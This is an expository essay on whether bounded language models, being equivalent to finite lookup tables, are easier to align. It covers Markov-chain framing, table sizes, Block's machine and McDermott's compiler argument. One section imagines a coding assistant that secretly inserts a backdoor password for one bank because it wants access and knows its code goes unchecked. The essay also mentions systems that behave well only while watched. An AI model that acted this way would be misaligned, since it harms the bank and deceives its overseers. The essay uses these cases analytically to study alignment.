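# Language models as finite lookup tables: what bounded inputs imply for capability and alignment

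## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, one of those pieces is picked, and the process repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model reads a limited amount of text at a time, in units from a fixed list, so it has only finitely many possible inputs. In principle, someone could replace it with a very long table listing its response to each one.

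Several writers have noticed that a language model with bounded inputs is equivalent to a finite lookup table. One could argue from this that the model's abilities may be limited and its behaviour may be possible to check, and that developers who want safe models should keep them small or short of memory.

### How a language model produces text

Text is divided into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary is the fixed set of all the tokens a model uses, and its size is V. A common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate it in *Large Language Models* with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, giving dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, which is replaced with e, giving ede. The string is now three symbols long instead of eight,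 and the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five. For English, the procedure starts with roughly a hundred characters and ends with about ten thousand tokens.

K is the length of the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. Text outside the window does not affect the next token. According to Robin Sloan's *What's the smallest possible LLM?* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 has a vocabulary of roughly 65,000 tokens and a window of roughly 200,000.

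What the model does with the tokens in its window is the next-token function, a map from each possible input to a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, define it in essentially this way:

f : {sequences of at most K tokens} → {probability distributions over V tokens}

With a finite vocabulary, the limit of K tokens makes the number of possible inputs finite. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) begins with an informal definition that also has a finite vocabulary, but it requires a next-symbol probability after every string of any length, and there are infinitely many of those. A bounded model is one whose vocabulary, context window and numerical precision are all finite. Finite precision means that the model stores and computes its numbers to a fixed number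 of digits, as every real computer does.

A model's parameters determine its next-token function. They are N stored numbers of b bits each, and they start out random. Training adjusts them step by step so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in a large body of text. After training, they stay fixed while the model is in use.

*"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), describes the steps that turn a distribution over tokens into text. The network produces a weight z for each token, and the software around it draws one token at random with probability proportional to exp(βz), which is called sampling. With a large β the draw nearly always picks the token with the highest weight, and with β near zero it hardly depends on the context. The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the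 input, drops the oldest token if the window is full, and runs the model again.

It is easy to forget the dropping of old tokens. Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, gives the example of a window that holds 2,048 zeros. The model almost certainly produces another zero, the oldest zero falls out, and the input is exactly what it was before. Someone watching the screen may count 5,000 zeros and expect a change, but the input has not changed, so neither have the probabilities. Nardo therefore uses two names: "Static GPT" for the next-token function and "Dynamic GPT" for the process that results from running it over and over. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.)

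### A toy model with fourteen inputs

All of this fits on one page if the model is small enough. For example, a model could have a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens. Its input can be one, two or three tokens long, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible inputs, excluding the empty one.

| Digits in the input | Possible inputs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2 |
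| 2 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | 8 |

The example comes from a notebook by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, translated into Chinese by ArthurChiao (2023), in *[译] GPT 是如何工作的*. Karpathy built a working model of this size and, for simplicity, fed it only the eight full-length inputs. He trained it for 50 steps on the sequence 111101111011110. In that sequence, 101 is always followed by 1, and the trained model gave 1 a probability of 79% after 101. The input 111 is followed by 1 half the time, and the model gave 1 a probability of 45% after it. The input 000 never occurs in the sequence, but the model still favoured 1 after it by roughly three to one. Karpathy attributes this to the design of the network, which has to produce some distribution even for inputs that were absent from training.

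Generation works as it does in a large model. Starting from 111, Karpathy's model drew a 0, which moved the window to 110. It then drew three 1s in a row, which moved the window to 101, then 011, then back to 111. Twenty draws produced a string that looks much like the training sequence, with some mistakes.

This toy model returns in later sections, because a person can write down everything it does.

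### Lookup tables and alignment

A lookup table is a program that stores an explicit entry for every input and only retrieves the one it needs. Sloan gives the example of a program that returns the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. It can multiply each number by itself, or it can store the list 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 and look up the answer. Both methods give the same results, but the list takes more storage and avoids the multiplication. Many video-game programmers accepted this tradeoff, especially in the early days.

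A lookup table for the toy model has 14 rows, each holding the probabilities of a 0 and a 1. In Karpathy's trained version, the row for 101 would list 21% for 0 and 79% for 1. The surrounding software, not the table, samples from these probabilities.

A system is aligned if it does, and aims to do, what its developers or users intend. The definition has two parts because a system could do what they want while aiming at something else, for instance if it behaved well only while they were watching. To illustrate the first part, suppose the toy's developers want it never to produce three consecutive zeros. Then the probability of a 0 must be zero in every row whose input ends in 00, namely the rows for 00, 000 and 100.

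Karpathy describes safety in much the same terms in the notebook that ArthurChiao translated. Some inputs and continuations are bad states, and a safe model has no probability of moving to them. His example is a token sequence spelling out a command that downloads and runs a script from a hostile website. He adds that a real model has too many bad states to list, so the model itself has to generalise from its training and give them negligible probability.

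### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A bounded model has finitely many possible inputs.
2. Any function with finitely many inputs has a lookup table that reproduces it.
3. A lookup table has limited abilities, has no goals, and is open to inspection entry by entry.
4. So bounding a model makes it easier to align, and tighter bounds make it easier still.

Premises 1 and 2 are mathematical claims, and the next section gives the proof that a bounded model and its table agree on every input. Premise 3 combines three claims, about capability, goals and inspection, any of which could hold without the others. Premise 4, which is also the conclusion, is that alignment gets gradually easier as the bounds tighten. This goes further than contrasting bounded systems with unbounded ones. Getting from premise 3 to premise 4 also requires the unstated assumption that what is true of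 the table is true of the model it reproduces.

This argument is a reconstruction from the work of several authors, and none of those named here defends all of it. Premise 1 has the widest support. Zekri and colleagues observe that all of a model's possible inputs can be listed because its vocabulary and context window are limited. They treat the model as a Markov chain whose states are the possible contents of the window. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Zekri and colleagues also trained a small model with two tokens and a window of three, and recorded its behaviour in a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns. Shalizi and Karpathy describe language models in similar terms, as does *Transformers as Markov processes*, which lists a finite set of states among the things a proof would have to show.

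For premise 2, Nardo calls the grid of transition probabilities "a look-up table" of the model's output on every possible window, and adds that nobody could store it. Sloan's table is slightly different because it records the correct next character for a given body of text, whereas the table in premise 2 records whatever the model would output, including its mistakes.

Premise 3 depends most on reconstruction. The closest claim to it is Nardo's description of Static GPT. Nardo argues that a single pass through the network has limited capabilities because it uses a fixed amount of computation. Nardo also considers it "unlikely to possess agency" and says that research into the inner workings of networks might soon make it predictable and controllable. But Nardo is describing one pass through a neural network, not a table, and holds that Dynamic GPT is far more capable and more likely to be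 an agent.

Premise 4 draws on Karpathy's picture of safety as the removal of bad transitions, and on a broader hope that limited systems are safer. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz proposes limiting what AI systems can do and affect as an alternative to solving alignment for unlimited systems. These limits apply to capabilities rather than to context windows or parameters.

### Three different bounds

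"Bounded" can refer to at least three quantities, which the argument tends to conflate: the length of the input, the number of parameters, and the memory kept between calls, where a call is one run of the model on one input.

Premise 1 relies on input length. For a given vocabulary, K alone determines how many inputs there are. Lengthening the toy's window from three digits to four would add the 16 four-digit strings and raise the total from 14 to 30.

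The number of parameters is separate from the number of possible inputs. Karpathy's toy model has 12,656 parameters but only 14 possible inputs. In the code that ArthurChiao reproduces, each position in the window has its own row of 16 numbers, so a fourth position would add just 16 parameters while more than doubling the number of inputs. In Baptista and colleagues' formulation, the learned parameters do not depend on sequence length, so one trained model can handle texts of different lengths. A developer could halve N without changing K, or halve K without changing N.

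Memory between calls needs more explanation because the window already acts as a kind of memory. In the simple loop, the window is the only thing that carries over from one token to the next. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each token takes about 15.6 bits to specify, so a 2,048-token window holds only about 4 kilobytes.

An example from Shalizi shows why a longer window can't replace persistent memory. A simple machine prints 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length. To predict the next digit optimally, a program needs to remember only one bit, whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A model that doesn't store this bit has to work it out from the window, which it can't do when the window contains only 1s, because the current block may have started before the window did. For the toy, this happens at one full-length input, 111. A longer window makes the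 failure rarer, but storing the bit would eliminate it.

Developers supply memory in several ways. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers, and it lasts only while it stays in the window. External memory consists of files, databases or messages that a model can write to and read back later, possibly long after the original text has left the window. An agent loop is software that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as a web search, and returns the results to the model. Karpathy remarks that the finite-state analysis quickly breaks down once such outside signals come in, because they add so many new states.

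With external memory or an agent loop, the toy model would still receive one of its 14 inputs at each call, and its table would still have 14 rows. But the table would describe one step of a larger system, whose next input could depend on a file written a thousand steps earlier. Premises 1 and 2 are about the model alone and depend on K, V and finite precision, not on N. Premise 4 refers only to "tighter bounds", which could mean a shorter window, fewer parameters or less memory. Proposals to restrict models differ over which of these to limit.

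## Why a bounded model equals a table, and how large the table is

Premises 1 and 2 together mean that a lookup table could replace a bounded model and no user could tell from the output. The proof is short and doesn't depend on how the model works inside. It holds even though the table for any useful model would be too large to build.

### The proof

An input has between one and K tokens. There are V inputs with one token, V² with two, and so on, so the total number M is

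M = V + V² + … + V^K

For the toy model, M is 14. When the vocabulary is large, nearly all inputs are full-length. With 50,257 tokens, only about one input in 50,000 is shorter.

For each input s, the next-token function f returns a distribution f(s), which is a list of V probabilities. We can build the table by running the model once on every input and recording the list it returns. Looking up s then gives f(s) for every s. The table is finite because it has M rows and each row holds V probabilities of finite precision. The digits of a probability such as 1/3 never end, but a bounded model rounds it to a fixed number of bits.

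If that number is 16, the toy's table takes 14 × 2 × 16 = 448 bits, or 56 bytes. Karpathy's network, with 16 bits for each of its 12,656 parameters, would take about 25 kilobytes, or some 450 times as much. For large models, the table is vastly larger than the network.

The proof assumes that the model always gives the same distribution for the same input, which holds while the parameters stay fixed. If a developer retrained the model, the builder would have to build the table again.

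The proof so far covers single tokens, but users see whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the window at that point. For example, in Karpathy's toy model, the probability of a 1 after 111 is 45%. Drawing a 1 leaves the window at 111, so the probability of drawing a 1 and then a 0 is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 25%. The table contains the same two probabilities, so their product is also the same. If the same sampling software uses the same random numbers with the model and the table, it produces the same text from both.

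A finite table can generate text of any length. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out whenever a new one is added, so the table never needs a row for more than K tokens. For example, after ten thousand digits ending in 101, the toy's software looks up the row for 101.

### The model as a Markov chain

Zekri and colleagues formalize this result by proving that a model with a finite vocabulary and context window, whatever kind of network it uses, is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are the model's possible inputs. A transition matrix describes the chain, with one row and one column for each state. The number in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and each row adds up to 1.

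Most moves are impossible because a step can only add one token and, if the window is full, drop the oldest. All of the toy's possible moves are listed below.

| Current input | Next input if the model draws 0 | Next input if the model draws 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 01 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 00 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110 | 111 |
| 000 | 000 | 001 |
| 001 | 010 | 011 |
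| 010 | 100 | 101 |
| 011 | 110 | 111 |
| 100 | 000 | 001 |
| 101 | 010 | 011 |
| 110 | 100 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 |

The transition matrix has 14 × 14 = 196 entries. Only two in each row can be non-zero, which makes 28 in total, or one in seven. This matches the general formula (V − 1)/(V^K − 1) that Zekri and colleagues derive. In Karpathy's trained model, for example, the row for 101 has 21% in the column for 010, 79% in the column for 011 and zeros in the other twelve. The matrix contains the same information as the lookup table, but it also shows the window's next contents and includes many zeros.

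The first six rows lead only to longer inputs, and inputs never get shorter, so after at most two steps the toy is among the eight full windows and stays there. If it runs for long enough, the share of time it spends in each window approaches a fixed value. These shares form the stationary distribution, which one more step leaves unchanged. Zekri and colleagues prove that each model has exactly one, so in the very long run the prompt doesn't affect the shares.

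K new tokens replace the entire window, so if every token always has some chance of being drawn, the model can get from any full window to any other in K steps. This condition fails when software always picks the most probable token. The model can then enter a loop, as with Nardo's window of zeros, and a different prompt might lead to a different loop.

Zekri and colleagues trained their own toy model on 40 digits in which each digit is 0 if the previous three have an even sum and 1 if they have an odd sum. (The paper prints 0 for both cases, apparently by mistake.) They then raised the model's transition matrix to the power of 100,000, which is equivalent to taking 100,000 steps. The resulting distribution was nearly uniform over the windows that had appeared in training. A sequence following this rule can visit at most four of the eight full windows, so the training data covered at most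 half of the rows for full windows, and the network filled in the rest.

The time it takes to reach the stationary distribution depends on the temperature, a setting of the sampling software that is the inverse of Shalizi's β. The toy model took about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at 2, but at 0.2 it had not reached the distribution after a million steps. Low temperatures make improbable tokens much rarer, so the model seldom departs from its most likely sequences. In Karpathy's row for 101, the probability of a 0 would rise from 21% to 34% at temperature 2, and fall to about 0.13% at 0.2.

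It also depends on K. Let ε be the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in exactly K steps. Zekri and colleagues prove that after n steps, where n is at least K, the chain's probabilities differ from the stationary ones by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete blocks of K steps, so each additional block multiplies the bound by 1 − 2ε. They plot the bound for several models with ε set to one in a million. The bound then falls to 1% after about 7 million tokens when K is 3 and after nearly 5 billion when K is 2,048.

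For large models, even this is far too optimistic. From any full window, the probabilities of being in each of the V^K full windows K steps later add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/V^K. This limit is 1/8 for the toy model. For a model with 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, it is about 1 in 10^9628, and the bound guarantees nothing until the model has written a comparable number of tokens. The chain might settle sooner, since this is only an upper bound. Zekri and colleagues suggest that the stationary distribution can serve as a proxy for a model's understanding of language. This seems a stretch, because people use language models by prompting them, and the stationary distribution is what remains once the prompt has stopped mattering.

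### The size of the table

The last example uses the vocabulary and window of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its table would have about 10^9628 rows with 50,257 probabilities in each. Zekri and colleagues put the total at about 10^9632 non-zero entries and compare it with the roughly 5 × 10^11 tokens in GPT-3's training data. Each training token gives one continuation of one input, so the data can cover fewer than one row in 10^9616.

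Windows have grown since then. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which has a window of 128,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a window of that length allows 10^640,000 inputs, and a million-token window would allow 10^5,000,000. Each additional token in the window multiplies the number of rows by the size of the vocabulary.

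The size of each row has little effect on the size of the table compared with the number of rows. Sloan allows 16 bits per row for Claude 3.7, enough to record one correct continuation, and calculates a total of 65,000^200,000 × 16 bits, or about 10^962,583 rows of 16 bits each. Storing all 65,000 probabilities in every row would raise the exponent by only about five.

Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory as a Markov Matrix* that most of these rows are gibberish. They contrast "The cat sat on the mat" with the same words in the order "Mat the on sat cat the". They estimate that the number of meaningful inputs is about V × r^(K−1), where r (b in their paper) is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next at a typical point. They say that r is far smaller than V but don't give a value.

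Scheibner and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at r. They gave language models English text and measured how many bits each model needed to encode the next token, given everything before it. More predictable text takes fewer bits. On one interpretation of their results, the uncertainty remaining after a long context is less than half a bit per character. One of their models averages 4.79 characters per token, which gives at most about 2.4 bits per token, the same uncertainty as choosing among about five equally likely tokens. With r at about five and a window of 128,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^92,000 meaningful inputs.

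So only about one input in 10^548,000 is meaningful, but even a table of only the meaningful inputs would be impossible to build, because the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The guess for r could easily be too high, since Scheibner and colleagues found that web text was still becoming more predictable after 10,000 characters of context. But even with r at 1.1, which leaves almost no choice about the next token, there would be more than 10^5,000 meaningful inputs. The number would fall to 10^80 only if r were about 1.0014.

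The table must also include gibberish inputs to be equivalent to the model, because the model returns a distribution for "Mat the on sat cat the" too, and a user can type it.

### The table-driven agent

AI textbooks have long used such a table as an example of how not to build an intelligent system. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. An agent's behavior is a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. Russell and Norvig observe that one could write this function as a table, which would be infinite unless the length of the perception history were limited. With a limit, one could fill in the table by trying every history on the agent and recording its action. If the agent acts partly at random, one would have to try each history many times to estimate the probabilities.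 A language model makes this repetition unnecessary because it outputs the probabilities directly.

Their table-driven agent adds each new perception to a list and looks up the whole list in the table. If there are P possible perceptions and the agent receives T of them in its lifetime, the table has P + P² + … + P^T entries. This is the formula for M with different letters. For an automated taxi with one camera, they put the table for an hour's driving at about 10^250,000,000,000 entries, which makes the tables for language models look modest. For chess they give at least 10^150. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar machine for conversation, which the next section discusses.)

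Russell and Norvig call this approach "doomed to failure" for four reasons. No physical agent could store the table, no designer would have time to create it, no agent could learn all the right entries from experience, and even if the table were small, the designer would have no guidance on how to fill it in. The first two reasons apply in full to premise 2, but the last doesn't, because the finished model supplies the entries.

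The third fits GPT-3's training data, which covered almost none of the rows. Yet GPT-3 writes sensible continuations of texts it has never seen, so it can't have learned its table one row at a time. In Zekri and colleagues' comparison, filling in a table by counting which token follows each input takes a number of examples that grows like V^K, while their bound on the number a language model needs grows only in proportion to V. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the bound concerns the average error over text drawn from the language and doesn't cover the accuracy of rows that ordinary text never reaches.

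They also put sequences from a Markov chain into the prompt of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and checked how well it estimated the chain's transition probabilities. Gemma did about as well as simple counting on a chain with three states, and better on one with 700. The larger chain came from a simulated random walk, so the rows of its transition matrix had a common pattern, which counting can't use because it treats every row separately.

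Russell and Norvig accept that the table-driven agent does the right thing if its table is correct. The challenge they set for AI is to get the same behaviour from a small program. Their example is the huge tables of square roots that engineers and schoolchildren used before the 1970s, which a five-line calculator program has replaced.

### Counting models and counting tables

Every bounded model has a table, but the converse is less obvious. Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove a result in this direction in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, showing that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. An n-gram model predicts each symbol from only the previous n − 1 symbols, so the toy's table is a 4-gram model. A transformer picks out earlier parts of the text with components called attention heads, and three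 heads are enough for a 4-gram model, one for each earlier symbol. The proof covers idealised forms of attention that can give most of the text no weight, but not the standard form, which always gives every earlier symbol some weight.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the transformer, but size limits how many functions a transformer can represent. A model with N parameters of b bits each can be written as a string of Nb bits. There are 2^(Nb) such strings, so a given network design can produce at most 2^(Nb) different next-token functions, and maybe fewer, because different parameters can produce the same function. Allowing a choice of a million designs would add only about 20 bits to the string.

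We need to count only deterministic tables, the simplest kind, which list a single next token for every input instead of a distribution. Each of the M rows can hold any of V tokens, so there are V^M such tables.

The toy has 2^14 = 16,384 possible deterministic tables, and its 12,656 parameters have far more possible settings than that, so counting doesn't rule out any table. If the toy's window were longer and its parameters were still 16-bit, the tables would outnumber the settings once the window reached 17 digits.

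GPT-3 has a window of 2,048 tokens, but its parameters couldn't store an arbitrary deterministic table for a window of even three. Its 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 × 10^12 bits. A table for a window of two tokens takes about 4 × 10^10 bits, which would fit easily, but a table for three takes about 2 × 10^15 bits, roughly 700 times more than GPT-3 has.

At that length, the parameters of a model of GPT-3's size allow at most 10^(8.4 × 10^11) functions, while there are more than 10^(10^9628) deterministic tables. So although every bounded model can be written as a table, a model of that size could reproduce almost none of the possible tables.

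In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg used the counting argument against a proposal to equip robots with a stored action for every situation. A robot with n two-valued sensors can face 2^n situations. Ginsberg compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible electronic circuits of a given size, and concluded that a typical plan needs a circuit with around 2^n components, even if the robot can only choose whether to act.

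He also considered the reply that most plans don't matter, since the useful ones might have short descriptions. He thought this was possible, but that its defenders had to show it. One of his examples was a robot stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 situations.

Ginsberg saw that the same count might seem to show that no machine can plan, since a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of components. He answered that people manage to work out what to do when they need to, and that a machine could imitate their methods because the world is fairly predictable. He wrote that this answer would fail if there were "no rhyme or reason to things".

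The same answer explains how GPT-3 can work. English is predictable enough that training can fit many of its regularities into 2.8 × 10^12 bits. A table filled in at random has no such regularities. The tables of trained models are therefore a tiny and very unusual minority of all possible tables, and what holds for lookup tables in general may not hold for them.

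## Same behaviour, different inner workings

Premise 3 includes the claim that a lookup table has no goals. A bounded model is behaviourally equivalent to its table, meaning that the two give the same output on every input, so according to the argument the model has no goals either. This follows only if having goals depends only on outputs. Philosophers have long debated whether intelligence depends only on outputs, and their standard example is a lookup table.

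### Block's machine

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer program, and the program passes if the judge can't tell which is which. McDermott (*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, 2013) credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with first mentioning, in 1956, that a program could pass by looking up its replies in a table. McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought a definition of machine thinking had to take account of how the machine arrives at its responses.

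*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a program that converses by looking up its replies. Programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour with at least one side's messages being sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a message A, the program finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second message, B. The judge answers with C, the program finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might base them all on one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

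Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block uses the machine to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He thinks Martians who made films and wrote for our journals would be intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us. But he thinks the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which might have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, though he admits he can't say exactly what it is.

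In a footnote, he adds that the machine has no mental states, so he would presumably accept premise 3's claim about a table's goals. But he would reject the step from the table to the model, because he argues that two systems can behave identically when only one has a mind.

If Block is right, the step from having an equivalent table to having no goals would also imply that people have no goals. He argues that programmers could in principle write a table for a robot's entire behaviour, not just its typing. An intelligent being could have eyes that send its brain pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, so the programmers could list a response to every sequence of them that fits in a given time. He thinks the same holds for human senses if the grain is fine enough. In that case, some table matches everything Aunt Bertha would do in the next hour, whatever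 happened to her.

Someone could reply that goals are just patterns of behaviour. In that case Aunt Bertha has goals, but so does any table that behaves as she does. Premise 3 is then wrong about tables, so the argument fails on this view of goals too.

### Could such a machine exist?

The obvious objection to Block is that his machine is impossibly large. He considers this himself, estimating roughly 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10^1500 conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, and one conceivable exception refutes a claim about what intelligence is. He also speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head.

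In *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how much information the laws of nature allow space and time to hold and transmit. He reports in a blog post about the paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a machine that had memorised its answers could pass a Turing Test of no more than a few seconds. McDermott estimates that the table of answers wouldn't fit in the observable universe even for a conversation of one message and one reply.

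Shieber and Block can both be right because they answer different questions. If a real machine talks sensibly for an hour, Shieber's result gives us good evidence that it isn't using a table of conversations. This makes the Turing Test more useful in practice, but it doesn't support premise 3. Shieber's result gives us a reason to think that a working language model is unlike its table on the inside.

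The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence could be redefined as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources needed. Block replied that accepting this definition would concede his point, since it depends on what happens inside the machine. He added that human brains might only postpone the explosion long enough to meet our needs, in which case a strict version of the definition would count people as unintelligent.

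### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott makes a different objection, which bears more directly on language models. He asks how anyone could produce the table, and suggests starting from a program that really thinks. He imagines that cognitive science succeeds and someone writes a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program stores facts, such as her husband's name, Herb. It reads a message, works out a reply, updates its stored facts and waits for the next message.

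A compiler, the software that turns a program into a form a computer can run, often rewrites programs to make them faster without changing what they do. McDermott applies rewriting of this kind to the Aunt Bertha program:

1. The judge can send only finitely many messages, so the compiler adds a separate branch to the program for each one.
2. Within a branch, the message and the stored facts are both fixed, so the compiler can work out the reply in advance and put it in the branch.
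3. The compiler does the same for the judge's next message, within every branch, and continues until an hour's worth of messages has run out.

The result is a lookup table, a huge list of conditions and replies. The stored facts are gone because the compiler no longer needs them. Herb's name now appears separately in every branch where the judge asks about Bertha's husband.

None of these steps changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott can't find one at which its intelligence would disappear. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table. On this view, the third premise is false for tables that copy a model, which are the ones that matter here.

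This isn't a convincing proof. A heap of sand can disappear one grain at a time without any grain making the difference. The second step also requires the compiler to run the Aunt Bertha program through every possible conversation, because even with the message and the stored facts fixed, working out the reply means running the program. That matters by McDermott's own reasoning. He refuses to count a table written by human actors as a fair entrant in the test, because the judge would really be talking to the actors. He begins with an actor who answers live, then imagines actors who prepare replies one message ahead, then two, and finds no delay long enough to break the connection between judge and actors. It is hard to see why this argument should apply to actors but not to a program with a mind of its own. If it applies to both, the table is a recording of the program's thinking, and it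 is still an open question whether a recording thinks.

Alignment researchers don't need to settle whether the table has goals, because either way its contents depend on the process that filled it. Block says that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, and he may be right about intelligence. But a table's history is the best evidence anyone has about entries that nobody has read. For example, a table copied from a model that deceives people contains all of that model's deceptive answers, each stored under the input that would have prompted it, while a table filled at random would mostly print gibberish.

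### One harmful entry

Suppose the developers of the toy model, who want it never to print three zeros in a row, train a new version. It should print 0 and 1 with equal probability, except when the last two digits are 00, when it should always print 1. Training goes wrong in one of the 14 rows, the row for 100, where the model always prints 0.

Whenever the window contains 100, this model prints a third zero and then a 1. In the long run, each of the eight full windows, including 000, occurs an eighth of the time. So one faulty row makes the model break the rule about once every eight digits. If the developers copy the model into a table, they copy the faulty row too, and the table breaks the rule just as often.

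The toy is too simple to have aims, so the other half of the problem needs a larger example. Imagine a coding assistant that writes good code for everyone except one bank, for which it adds a secret password to the login page. At least three systems could do this:

- a model that picked up the password from a bad example in its training data
- a model that wants access to banks and has worked out that this one doesn't check its code
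- a table copied from either model

If all three give the same output on every input, no test of their outputs could tell them apart, but they would respond differently to a repair. Correcting the table's entry for the bank leaves every other entry unchanged. Retraining on a corrected example would probably fix the first model as well. The second might stop adding the password for this bank and start adding it for another, because it would still have the same aim.

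Two models that behave identically on every input may stop doing so once they are retrained, and developers retrain their models often. A model's aims help determine how it will behave after retraining.

Alignment covers both what a system does and what it aims to do, and the existence of an equivalent lookup table makes a model no safer in either respect. A table copied from a misaligned model behaves exactly as the model does, so its behaviour is just as misaligned. Systems that behave identically can still have different aims, so the table's lack of goals is no evidence about the model's goals.

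### Ruling out a table by its length

We can infer something about a program's inner workings from its outputs if we also know its length. A program that computes x + 1 has the same length whether we test it on ten numbers or ten million, whereas a lookup table needs another entry for each new number.

Researchers in agent foundations, who study the theory of goal-directed systems, have used this to work out how short a table can be. Suppose a program answers n different questions correctly and all n answers are different too. A table of these pairs has 2n entries, and it has to store them so that no two can be confused. Let lᵢ be the length in bits of entry i. For the entries to be readable one after another without separators, their lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

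2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1

Making some entries shorter forces others to be longer. The total is smallest when all the entries have the same length, log₂(2n) bits, so the whole table takes at least

2n log₂(2n) bits

If a program gets all n answers right and is shorter than a table of those answers, it isn't a table. For example, a million-bit program that appeared to add a thousand zeros to any input would have to pass about 31,500 tests before we could rule out a table.

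Setting the formula equal to the 2.8 × 10^12 bits in GPT-3's parameters gives n of about 39 billion. A model of that size that correctly answered more than 39 billion different prompts, each with a different answer, couldn't be storing them all in a table. If each answer is a single token, many prompts will share an answer, so the answers can be stored in fewer bits. With the answers spread evenly over GPT-3's vocabulary, the threshold rises to about 53 billion prompts.

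The bound assumes that a table stores every input in some form. A program could instead use the input to calculate a position in memory and store only the output there, which takes less space. Some tasks are too large even for this. There are 10^12 ways to choose two whole numbers below a million, and each sum takes about 21 bits to store. Storing only the sums would take 2.1 × 10^13 bits, over seven times as many as GPT-3 has.

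In practice, a few random questions would be enough to detect a model that only looks up answers. A table the size of GPT-3 could hold at most about 14% of these sums. If a model relied only on such a table, the chance that the table contained all of 20 randomly chosen sums would be less than one in 10^17. So a model of this size that reliably adds six-digit numbers must be doing some calculation.

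Many programs are partly a table and partly an algorithm. Schoolchildren learn addition this way. They memorise the sums of single digits, which takes 200 entries if we list each pair of digits with and without a carried 1, and then apply the table column by column. They need both the table and the rule for carrying, which together let them add numbers of any length.

In McDermott's example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and asks about it later. A pure table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer could merge these branches by storing the name in one place and retrieving it when needed. Block suggests shrinking his machine with tricks of this general sort, each of which replaces some of the table with a method. McDermott objects that anyone who found enough of them would be doing AI research.

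So the bound rules out one end of a spectrum. It doesn't tell us which method a program uses, and knowing that a program calculates sums doesn't tell us whether it has goals. (A later section asks whether short programs have to be agent-like.)

### Memory and method in trained networks

Some people use "lookup table" loosely, to describe how language models succeed. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a large language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Models have seen more data than any person but are worse at generalising from it, so the theory predicts that a task's rarity matters more for models than for people. The essay's example is chmess, which is chess with slightly different rules.

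This differs from the table in premise 2, which has an entry for every input, including chmess. The theory is about which of those entries are good. It also depends on the phrase "sufficiently similar", since a program that only retrieved stored examples would fail on any question with a single word changed. Recognising that two tasks are similar and adapting the answer from one to the other takes some kind of computation.

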